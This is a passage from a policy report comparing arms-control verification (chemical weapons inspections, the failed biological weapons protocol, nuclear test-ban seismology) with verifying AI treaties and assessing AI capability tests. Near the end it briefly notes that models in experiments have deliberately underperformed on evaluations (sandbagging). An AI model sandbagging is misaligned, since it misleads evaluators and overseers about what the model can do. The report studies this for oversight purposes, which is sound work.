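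Syria shows the limits of a system built on declarations. It joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of American strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. The OPCW oversaw the removal of the stockpile that Syria declared, but for years considered the declaration incomplete. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors gained wide access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. By January 2026, Syria had 26 declared sites and more than 100 others that might have been involved in the weapons program, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May, with the new government's help, the OPCW found a large quantity of undeclared weapons, and in August its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث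 برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports.

In Syria, as in Iraq, inspectors got full access only after a change of government. But the Syrian case is less discouraging about detection, because the OPCW had noticed gaps in Syria's account long before 2024. The response to those gaps was weak, as Iklé would have predicted.

Plant inspections were designed to stop stockpiling for war, and they have almost no chance of finding the small amount of poison an assassin needs. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Britain accuses Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, and says Russia is using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* calls this the gravest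 threat to the treaty. Russia denies the poisonings. Treaty members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019.

Even openly acknowledged chemical weapons can remain after the deadlines for destroying them. *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (Global Times, Chinese state media, 2026) reports China's complaint that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War.

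States appear never to have used their right to a challenge inspection. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) say that such inspections go unused when a great power protects the suspect. Syria, which Russia protected, fits that explanation. An accuser also takes a risk, because an inspection that found nothing would help to clear the suspect. Bernauer warned in 1990 that inspectors might indeed struggle to find a "smoking gun". The right may still deter some cheating, but there is no way to measure how much.

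### How far the comparison with AI goes

In an AI treaty, data centres would take the place of chemical plants, and training compute would take the place of yearly tonnages. The treaty's schedules, which list the chemicals it controls, are harder to match. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of checking whether a substance is present. But sarin is among the easiest chemicals for the treaty to handle. Chips are more like phosgene, which is both a poison gas and a raw material for plastics. The treaty deals with phosgene through declarations, high thresholds and occasional visits.

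Phosgene has a fixed formula, and a laboratory can identify it beyond reasonable dispute. No equivalent test can determine whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, as the uplift trials showed. Evaluators would need something like the proficiency tests, in which the organisers know the right answer, before an inspectorate could rely on their findings.

Tonnage is also a better measure of the danger from chemical weapons than compute is of the danger from AI. A country needs many tonnes of chemicals to fight with them, and France described the 1,000 to 2,000 tons it wanted to keep as militarily significant. The 30-tonne declaration threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is far below that. Nobody has established a comparable figure for AI training, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. A small breach could also matter much more with AI, because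 a single stolen or secretly trained model can be copied without limit.

The chemical industry had less at stake than AI developers do. Companies accepted paperwork and some risk to their trade secrets, but the treaty banned a product that hardly any of them sold. A limit on frontier training would restrict the main business of the companies it covered, so their support would be harder to win, even if inspections exposed no trade secrets.

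In June 2026, after a research event at Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues published a proposal for an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW's institutional design, especially how it involves industry. They draw on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an international body's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. The researchers see this as a strong precedent for an international inspectorate, though the figure also means slightly more than half of the multilateral cases used something else. The database also includes only treaties that states concluded, and the proposal sets aside whether the United States and China would agree to one.

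The inspectorate would have three layers. A monitoring network would track electricity use, chip exports, cloud computing patterns and data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when the network detected an anomaly or a member asked. Unusual computing activity would also automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because the researchers argue that verification "cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse". They point to the challenge inspections in the chemical weapons treaty, which have gone unused.

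The OPCW's record supports the idea, since it has carried out thousands of routine visits, which involve no accusation. Automatic visits would also make false alarms less damaging. In the earlier worked example, a false alarm ended the deal. If it led only to a visit, a network that monitored 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each year would cause ten unnecessary inspections, few compared with the OPCW's yearly total.

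Automatic triggers would still depend on information that governments and companies control, and a state planning to cheat could falsify its electricity figures or chip records. Governments would also have to agree in advance on what counts as an anomaly, and a powerful state could use that negotiation to set the trigger too high to detect its own violations. If a visit found a violation, the other members would still have to decide whether to act against a country with powerful allies.

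An AI inspectorate's staff would be expensive, and their methods would quickly become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. They add that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The OPCW has spent ten years on a proficiency test for toxins and has not finished. At that pace, an AI inspectorate would be testing for capabilities that developers had surpassed several generations earlier.

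## Biological weapons: a treaty with no means of checking

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A member that suspects another can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but Russia and the four other permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 the treaty's support unit had three staff, according to Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*

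### Why states signed without inspections

*Biological Inspections in Iraq* (2014) recounts that talks moved quickly once President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969 and the Soviet Union had joined the negotiations. Relations between the two superpowers had briefly improved. Harack and colleagues note that the great powers also doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Treaty members would have to use their own intelligence services to detect each other's breaches.

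The Soviet Union helped found the treaty but evidently valued the weapons more. It kept and expanded its offensive programme, partly inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the American delegation to the talks on repairing the treaty, recalls in *The BWC Protocol* that Russian diplomats were still blaming contaminated meat later in the 1990s.

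The United States had suspicions about Sverdlovsk but could not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. The truth came out when the government changed, as later happened in Syria.

### Why biology is hard to inspect

Chemical weapons have to be made by the tonne, but living agents multiply. Bacteria that double every hour increase a millionfold in 20 hours, so a milligram could become a kilogram within a day, given enough nutrients and a suitable vessel. A government could therefore destroy its stock before inspectors arrived and regrow it later from a frozen vial. Ward adds that a few kilograms spread over a city could sicken or kill many thousands of people, that the equipment to make that much could fit in a single room, and that almost all of it has civilian uses.

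Quantity limits work for chemicals but not for biological agents, which multiply. A laboratory allowed to hold 100 grams of an agent could grow it to a kilogram in fewer than four doublings. Russia nevertheless proposed in the 1990s that inspectors presume a site innocent if its stocks were below set limits. Ward suspected that Russia wanted to shelter a continuing weapons programme. Whatever Russia's motive, such limits would have protected anyone who kept a small stock and planned to grow it.

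The number of sites is another obstacle. In a July speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that economics confines the production of chemical weapon ingredients to a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. By contrast, he put the number of biological sites relevant to the treaty in the United States alone in the thousands, if not tens of thousands, and said that they changed often.

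Suppose a country has 10,000 such sites, declares 500 and receives 50 random visits a year. A secret project housed at random in one of the 10,000 has a 0.5% chance of a visit in any year, and a project at an undeclared site has no chance of one. In the earlier example, deterring even the weakest temptation to cheat required an 11% chance of detection. Intelligence and inspections on request would raise the chance of detection, but random visits alone would barely change it.

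### Twenty-one measures

The discovery of Iraq's biological weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War revived interest in inspections. The United States blocked formal negotiations that year, arguing that no international body could verify the ban, but agreed to a technical study. The group of government experts that carried out the study, known as VEREX, met four times between March 1992 and September 1993.

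In their *Report* (1993), the experts identified 21 possible measures. Twelve of the measures on their first list could be used from outside a site, including declarations, satellite images, trade data and monitoring of scientific publications. The other nine required access, including interviews, sampling, audits, medical examinations of staff and permanent instruments. The experts assessed how well each measure could distinguish permitted from prohibited work, what it would cost and how it would affect trade secrets.

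The experts agreed that no single measure could conclusively separate permitted from prohibited activity. Combinations could do better, and they most often suggested combining declarations with other measures. But any combination would still have some weaknesses, and many measures needed an agreed list of dangerous agents, which the experts found difficult to draw up. They nevertheless concluded that some measures would strengthen the treaty.

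Ward dismisses these results as "vague and inconclusive". The criticism is partly fair, because the experts' summary gives no estimate of how often any measure would detect cheating. But the summary also did not support the American position that verification was hopeless.

The Netherlands and Canada also reported on a joint trial inspection of a large vaccine plant, and Britain reported on one of a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three said the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. This is some evidence against one of the main objections to inspection, though two plants are a small sample. The trials could not show whether inspectors would detect a weapons programme, since neither plant was hiding one.

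### The draft protocol and its rejection

In 1994 the treaty's members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition, or protocol. The Clinton administration largely shared its predecessor's doubts about verification technology but, unlike its predecessor, supported negotiations because it thought more openness could still deter violations.

The group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. Its draft called for declarations of certain sites, random visits to some of them and investigations of suspected breaches. By the end the draft had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording, and most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification". In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who had also led VEREX, offered a shorter compromise text.

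The United States rejected the protocol on 25 July and said that no changes would make it acceptable. Mahley argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, and that random visits would fall mostly on countries unlikely to be cheating. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. Mahley also argued that declarations broad enough to cover all American work on defences against biological weapons would expose secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, he was claiming that deterring cheating would require more openness than the United States could safely accept.

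Companies reinforced this position. Revill and colleagues cite the former UN weapons inspector Nikita Smidovich, who said chemical companies accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" about their industry's role in chemical weapons. Drug and biotechnology companies felt no such guilt and feared losing trade secrets.

Pearson, Dando and Sims called the rejection a huge mistake in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). They saw the protocol as part of a "web of deterrence", along with export controls, medical defences and a firm response to any use of the weapons. Together these would persuade a government that biological weapons were not worth having, even if no single part could. By their count, more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states were willing to use Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision.

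Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, which could have exposed Sverdlovsk. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds, and Iran would not accept a protocol unless its demands on trade in biological technology were met. The group decided by consensus, so one government could block the result. A country could also support the text as a starting point without accepting its contents. But Ward left the delegation in February 2001, before Tóth's text appeared, and the support that Pearson and colleagues counted makes failure look less certain than he suggests.

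A perfect detector would have answered Mahley's main complaint, but it would not have satisfied Iran, whose demands concerned trade, or Pakistan, which wanted to be able to keep inspectors out.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

The case of Iraq can support both sides of the argument over whether the ban is "unverifiable". UN inspectors there had far more access than any negotiated treaty would allow, because the defeated government had to accept inspections anywhere, at any time. The government declared research at a single site, Salman Pak, and hid the rest. Before inspectors arrived, officials removed documents, decontaminated buildings and prepared cover stories.

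*Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005), an account of the UN inspections in Iraq, describes the visits to Al Hakam, the main biological weapons production plant. Iraq presented it as a factory for products such as vaccines and microbial protein. Inspectors took samples in September 1991, and the one laboratory that tested them found no warfare agents. On later visits, inspectors noticed air defences, bunker-style buildings and a weak economic case for the factory. But they applied the standards of richer countries and assumed that a weapons plant would have better safeguards against leaks, when Iraq had accepted more risk to its workers.

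The inspectors made progress by accounting for supplies. In autumn 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists, they compared the growth media (nutrients for culturing microbes) that Iraq had acquired with what they could trace. Iraq had imported 42 tonnes, and inspectors found 22 tonnes unused. Iraqi officials claimed hospitals had used the missing 20 tonnes for diagnosis, but as The Trench, a disarmament website, explains, the types and amounts made no sense for that purpose. Under this pressure, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents at Al Hakam.

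In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen weapons programmes, left Iraq. Iraq then admitted production at two more sites. One was a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah that inspectors had been visiting since 1991. They knew it could make weapons agents but judged it legitimate because Iraq had not altered its original design, and they took no samples there before 1995.

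Supporters of inspection can point out that accounting forced the first confession before Kamel left, and that the inspectors concluded even a highly secretive programme "cannot be hidden in its entirety". Sceptics can reply that this took four years of almost unlimited access, that the inspectors missed Al Dawrah until Iraq confessed, and that the missing supplies amounted to tonnes. A government that needed a few kilograms of agent would leave a much smaller gap in the accounts. The negative samples from Al Hakam also show that a cheat can present the result of a poor test as proof of innocence.

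The two sides also judged verification by different standards. Mahley wanted inspections to give accurate and complete information about compliance, and the experience in Iraq suggests that small programmes could prevent this. Pearson and colleagues wanted a protocol that made cheating harder and riskier. The earlier worked example supports this second standard when the temptation to cheat is small, but it does not show that the 2001 protocol would have provided even the modest chance of detection needed.

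### The talks since 2022

Members agreed in 2022 to discuss verification again, after a 21-year deadlock, and set up a working group on seven subjects. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers the group's August 2026 meeting day by day. By the end, delegates had at least provisionally accepted 93.5% of the group's draft report. They were further from a system of inspection than that figure suggests, because the verification section mainly sets out what a further group would discuss. Delegates still disagreed about whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding, and the United States had raised questions about this.

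Agreement on individual paragraphs also lapses if members cannot agree on the whole document. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Trade is again a major obstacle. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute between states that want easier access to biological technology and states that insist on their right to restrict exports.

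In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty using an AI verification system. He gave no technical details. AI could plausibly speed up some of the methods on the VEREX list, such as searching scientific publications and comparing trade records. The growth media in Iraq show how useful trade records can be. But the VEREX experts thought such methods were not enough by themselves, and if a program flagged a suspicious laboratory, governments would still have to agree on who could enter it. Revill and colleagues similarly argue that even the best technology is of little use without an accepted procedure for invoking it.

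The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons under rules that the General Assembly approved in 1990. This procedure does not cover secret production, which the protocol was meant to address. In October 2026, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked for a review of the rules, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

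### Which AI rules resemble biology

One hidden copy of a model's weights, like one frozen vial of a pathogen, is enough to restore everything an inspector saw destroyed. Training the largest models is more like making chemicals in bulk, because it takes so much equipment and time. Checking compliance with an AI rule is therefore more like checking a ban on biological weapons or one on chemical weapons, depending on what someone would need to break the rule.

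| AI rule | What a cheat would need | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | Thousands of chips running for months | Chemical plants |
| Duty to declare large data centres | A way to hide a large building and its power supply | Chemical plants |
| Limit on offering a model to millions of users | Many chips, and customers who keep quiet | Chemical plants |
| Order to delete a model | One hidden copy of the weights | Organisms |
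| Ban on adapting an open-weight model for weapons work | Far less compute than the original training | Organisms |
| Ban on using AI to design biological weapons | Access to a capable model and a plausible civilian purpose | Organisms |

A ban on publishing model weights fits neither group. Breaches are easy to detect because publication is public, but by then the copies can't be recalled.

AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect. Anthrax occurs naturally in soil, so a government can start a weapons programme without using a large facility. Someone has to train a frontier model before anyone can copy it, which gives inspectors one stage to watch. Theft weakens this advantage, since a thief can skip the training.

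Chips also resemble Iraq's growth media in that inspectors can count them. They are easier to account for in one respect, because a chip remains after each job, while microbes consume the growth media. But a count would not show what the chips had computed. A declared data centre could train a forbidden model for a few weeks between ordinary jobs, just as the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah made weapons agents with equipment designed for vaccines.

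AI rules that can be verified now, like the chemical weapons ban, can also become hard to verify, like the biological weapons ban. Suppose that reaching a certain capability takes 10,000 chips today and that better methods cut the requirement to a third of its previous level each year. After four years it would take about 120 chips, few enough to fit in an ordinary server room. Inspectors who could once enforce a cap by watching a few dozen large sites would then have to search for small ones, which is much harder. Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold each year, but each reduction would bring in more universities and ordinary businesses, until the list of sites to inspect began to resemble the one Mahley thought impossible to compile.

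## Nuclear test bans: detection research before the treaty

Test bans are the clearest case of measurement research coming before agreement. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were the hardest to identify. Seismologists spent the next three decades learning to identify them, and in 1996 governments agreed on the text of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits every nuclear explosion. The treaty has not entered into force, although its monitoring network works.

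### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Distant observers can detect a nuclear explosion in the air or the sea by its sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion traps its debris, so they depend on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test, Rainier, in September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as Rainier's.

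In 1958 Soviet and Western experts accepted only one way of telling underground explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The method proved unreliable because the waves often grow gradually out of background noise, so analysts cannot see which way the ground moved first.

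A better method compares body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along its surface. Underground explosions produce much weaker surface waves than shallow earthquakes with equally strong body waves. One American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, where a comparable earthquake would have reached about 6.1. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so the explosion's surface waves were roughly 160 times weaker. The average difference in a study of Nevada explosions and earthquakes was smaller, about sixfold.

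Analysts need this wave comparison for only a few events, because at magnitude 4.5 and above they can identify 90% as earthquakes from their depth or their location well out to sea. James Brune and colleagues did not publish an early version until June 1963, a month before the final treaty talks.

### Disputed data

Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and recommended a network of about 170 control posts. They expected it to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, although they had data from only one underground nuclear test, Rainier. American tests that October supplied more data, and in January 1959 American negotiators said the threshold was nearer 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that monitors could not distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion,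 but Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero.

Scientists met again in late 1959 to examine the new data. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that each scientist's position matched his nationality. The Americans calculated that a 1-kiloton test would register as magnitude 3.65, and the Soviets 4.2. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the lower American figure more than triples the number that could be confused with such a test. The Americans put that number at 25,000 a year worldwide, while the Soviets said 7,400 and later 3,000.

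Later measurements allow a rough check of the American and Soviet figures. Seismologists now count about 7,500 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more. By later formulas, a 1-kiloton test registers about magnitude 3.9 in Nevada and 4.45 at the main Soviet test site. About 9,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as the Nevada test, and about 2,700 at least as strong as the Soviet one. The American figure was therefore almost three times too high even for Nevada, and the final Soviet figure was about right for Soviet territory.

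By 1960, Soviet engineers had exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those of a 5-kiloton test in Nevada. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, would not accept the claim without details to confirm it.

Latter had also calculated that a country could conceal a test by exploding the bomb in a large enough cavity, which could weaken its seismic signal up to 300-fold. An American expert panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was working out how to evade one, but Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, presented the theory alongside Latter. Building such a cavity was harder than the theory suggested. An American research project budgeted $3.2 million and a year's work for a cavity that could hold a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction,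 even though the work did not have to be secret.

Some of the doubts about seismic detection were well founded. In December 1961 the United States exploded Gnome, a 3-kiloton nuclear device, in a New Mexico salt formation. Analysts who used its seismic signals estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, but it was actually about 350 metres deep. They would have classed the test as an earthquake based on that estimate.

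### Three inspections or seven

The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some events that instruments could not identify. The Soviet Union regarded such visits as a cover for spying. The two sides moved closer on yearly inspections in Soviet territory but never agreed.

| Period | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 to mid-1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
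| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), Kennedy was willing to go down to six or even five. Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that both final numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that no seismologist had derived them.

A rough calculation supports him. In 1962 American officials expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above. If 12 of these were earthquakes and one was a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would have had a 23% chance of reaching the test and seven would have had a 54% chance. In the earlier worked example, a detection rate of 11% deterred the weakest temptation to cheat, so three visits would have been enough. Deterring the next one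 required 67%, which even seven visits would not have reached.

Both quotas would have been weak against smaller tests. The Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, and if analysts could not distinguish any of them from explosions, seven random visits would have had a 4% chance of including the site of a secret test.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear fits Coe and Vaynman's account, in which a state refuses monitoring because it would reveal more than whether the state is complying. Better seismology could have eased the conflict by reducing the number of events inspectors needed to visit. Instead, the three governments banned tests only in the environments each could monitor with its own equipment, and the 1963 treaty does not provide for inspections.

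### Project Vela

Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. In March 1959 a government panel under Lloyd Berkner called for much more, and in September the Defense Department started Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. The yearly research budget then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, and rose to $18 million by 1982.

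Vela included a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations, most outside the United States. Researchers found that instruments in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five or ten. Better records lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963.

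This progress depended heavily on continued testing. Richards and Zavales attribute the great improvements to the monitoring of underground weapons tests after 1963, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of these over three decades. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the 1963 treaty on conditions that included better monitoring and an extensive underground testing programme. The military therefore wanted Vela's results whether or not a wider ban followed.

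### Measuring the size of a test

The United States and the Soviet Union next agreed on a weaker limit, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same cap for individual explosions for civilian purposes such as excavation. Both countries said they were observing the limits, but the US Senate did not approve the treaties until 1990.

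Monitors could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, so the dispute moved to how accurately they could measure its size. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada tests overstates Soviet yields. The same formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965. In 1977 an Air Force review panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, blame this choice for repeated American accusations between 1981 and 1990 that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

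Officials also misused the margin of error. American seismic estimates were then accurate to within a factor of two, and a Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, so a country that cheated could not have counted on an error in its favour.

President Reagan asked for a different method, CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country attended a test at the other's site. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismic stations measured 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. The CORRTEX reading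 was within the method's stated 30% error, but the experiment did not support claims that seismic methods were inferior.

CORRTEX also needed a hole next to an announced test, so it could not detect a secret one. Frank Gaffney, a senior defence official under Reagan, wrote soon after leaving the administration that opponents of further limits saw this as an advantage, because time spent on the method would delay a complete ban. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal for 12 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from that country.

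### The network for a complete ban

From 1976, seismologists from Eastern, Western and neutral countries worked together in the Group of Scientific Experts, attached to the disarmament conference in Geneva. They designed a shared global network and practised exchanging data in worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Daley credits the group with developing ideas that negotiators later wrote into the 1996 treaty. Its members had years to settle technical methods, whereas the scientists of 1959 had a few weeks, with a treaty at stake.

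The treaty's network includes 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which help identify events. Other stations record sound waves in the air and sea or sample the air for radioactive material. Richards and Zavales expected the primary stations to detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America.

North Korea, which never signed the treaty, conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's monitoring network recorded all six, including the first, which had a yield below a kiloton and took place while many stations were unfinished. Seismic waves show that an explosion happened but not that it was nuclear. Radioactive gas can prove that, but the network detected none after the 2009 test. On-site inspectors could look for such evidence, but the treaty doesn't allow inspections until it is in force.

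According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several key countries have not. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, still counts the treaty as a success because no signatory has tested a nuclear weapon since signing. India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, had not signed. Signatories have kept this impressive record without the inspections that the treaty provides for.

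### Cause or excuse

Historians disagree about how much doubts about seismic detection mattered in 1963. Barth says that the superpowers settled for a limited treaty because they could not agree on how to detect small underground tests. Richards and Zavales also give the perceived weakness of seismology a large role. Burr and Montford put more weight on politics, including Khrushchev's dislike of inspectors and the Joint Chiefs' wish to continue testing in all environments. Van der Vink and Paine make the strongest case that doubts about detection were an excuse, but their evidence comes mainly from the 1980s.

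The evidence suggests that limited detection ability was a real but partial cause of the failure to reach a complete ban in 1963. Leaders on both sides apparently wanted one. The United States demanded fewer inspections as the data improved, as one would expect if its concern was sincere, although the Cuban Missile Crisis also made both sides more flexible. Bethe's support for the cavity theory and the error over Gnome also suggest that the uncertainty was genuine. But Kennedy would probably have lacked the Senate votes for a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections. Monitoring reached the desired level a few years later, yet governments kept testing for decades.

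Good seismology was probably necessary for a complete test ban, since opponents could otherwise have pointed to real gaps in detection. But it was not enough, because military leaders still wanted new weapons. By the 1980s, opponents were mostly using technical doubts as an excuse.

Researchers who build tools for checking AI agreements now cite this history as a model. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026), from Amodo, an engineering firm building a verification system, names Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as inspirations. An AI version would have to detect something less stable than the physics of an explosion, and it would need to move faster. Vela took most of a decade to reach the standard that negotiators wanted in 1963, and the Group of Scientific Experts took two decades. Daley therefore proposes short rounds of joint testing that governments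 can begin unofficially, before their treaty positions become fixed.

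## How reliable tests of AI models are

Evaluators of AI models rarely have a known figure to compare with their measurements. American and Soviet scientists had one when they measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, because the host country knew how large a bomb it had built. AI evaluators usually give a model a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and treat the score as a sign of what the model could do elsewhere. In 2026 OpenAI and the research group Epoch AI checked the tasks in well-known benchmarks and found errors in a large share of them.

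### What a law needs from a test

Suppose a law requires extra security for any model that solves more than half the tasks on a hacking benchmark. A company that wants to avoid this requirement will look for faults in the test, and so will critics who think dangerous models can score below the threshold. The test needs five properties to withstand their scrutiny.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
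|---|---|---|
| Validity | The tasks measure the ability that the law names | The model passes by remembering published answers |
| Reliability | A second competent tester gets about the same score | Another laboratory words the instructions differently and gets 45% |
| Coverage | The tasks include the situations that matter | A model that can attack power grids passes unnoticed because no task involves them |
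| Resistance to gaming | Nobody can move the score without changing the ability | The developer submits a weakened version |
| Link to harm | Lawmakers know roughly how much more damage a higher score implies | Nobody can say why the limit is 50% and not 70% |

Some of these properties conflict. If testers publish their tasks, other laboratories can repeat the test, but developers may then train their models on the answers, deliberately or not.

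### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, as long as the model doesn't cheat. Its real ability may be much higher, because it may fail tasks that it could do under other conditions. The instructions may have been poor, a useful tool may have been missing, or the model may have refused for safety reasons. In experiments, models have also underperformed on purpose, a behavior researchers call sandbagging.

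The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its test result. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models repeated attempts at 79 hacking tasks. One model had mixed results on 45 tasks (57%), solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other had mixed results on 39 (49%). An average score hides this variation, although an attacker may need only one success. They suggest that future exercises also record whether a model succeeds at least once in a set number of attempts.

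Studies of human users have the same limitation. In the computer-based biology study described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of participants with LLM access never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because others could build easier-to-use interfaces and laboratory software around the same models.

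A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the developer ran the test and wanted a low score. A high score is stronger evidence of danger, but only if it reflects a real ability.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

From 2024, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI models' programming skill. Each problem comes from a real bug in an open-source project. The model receives a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and it succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

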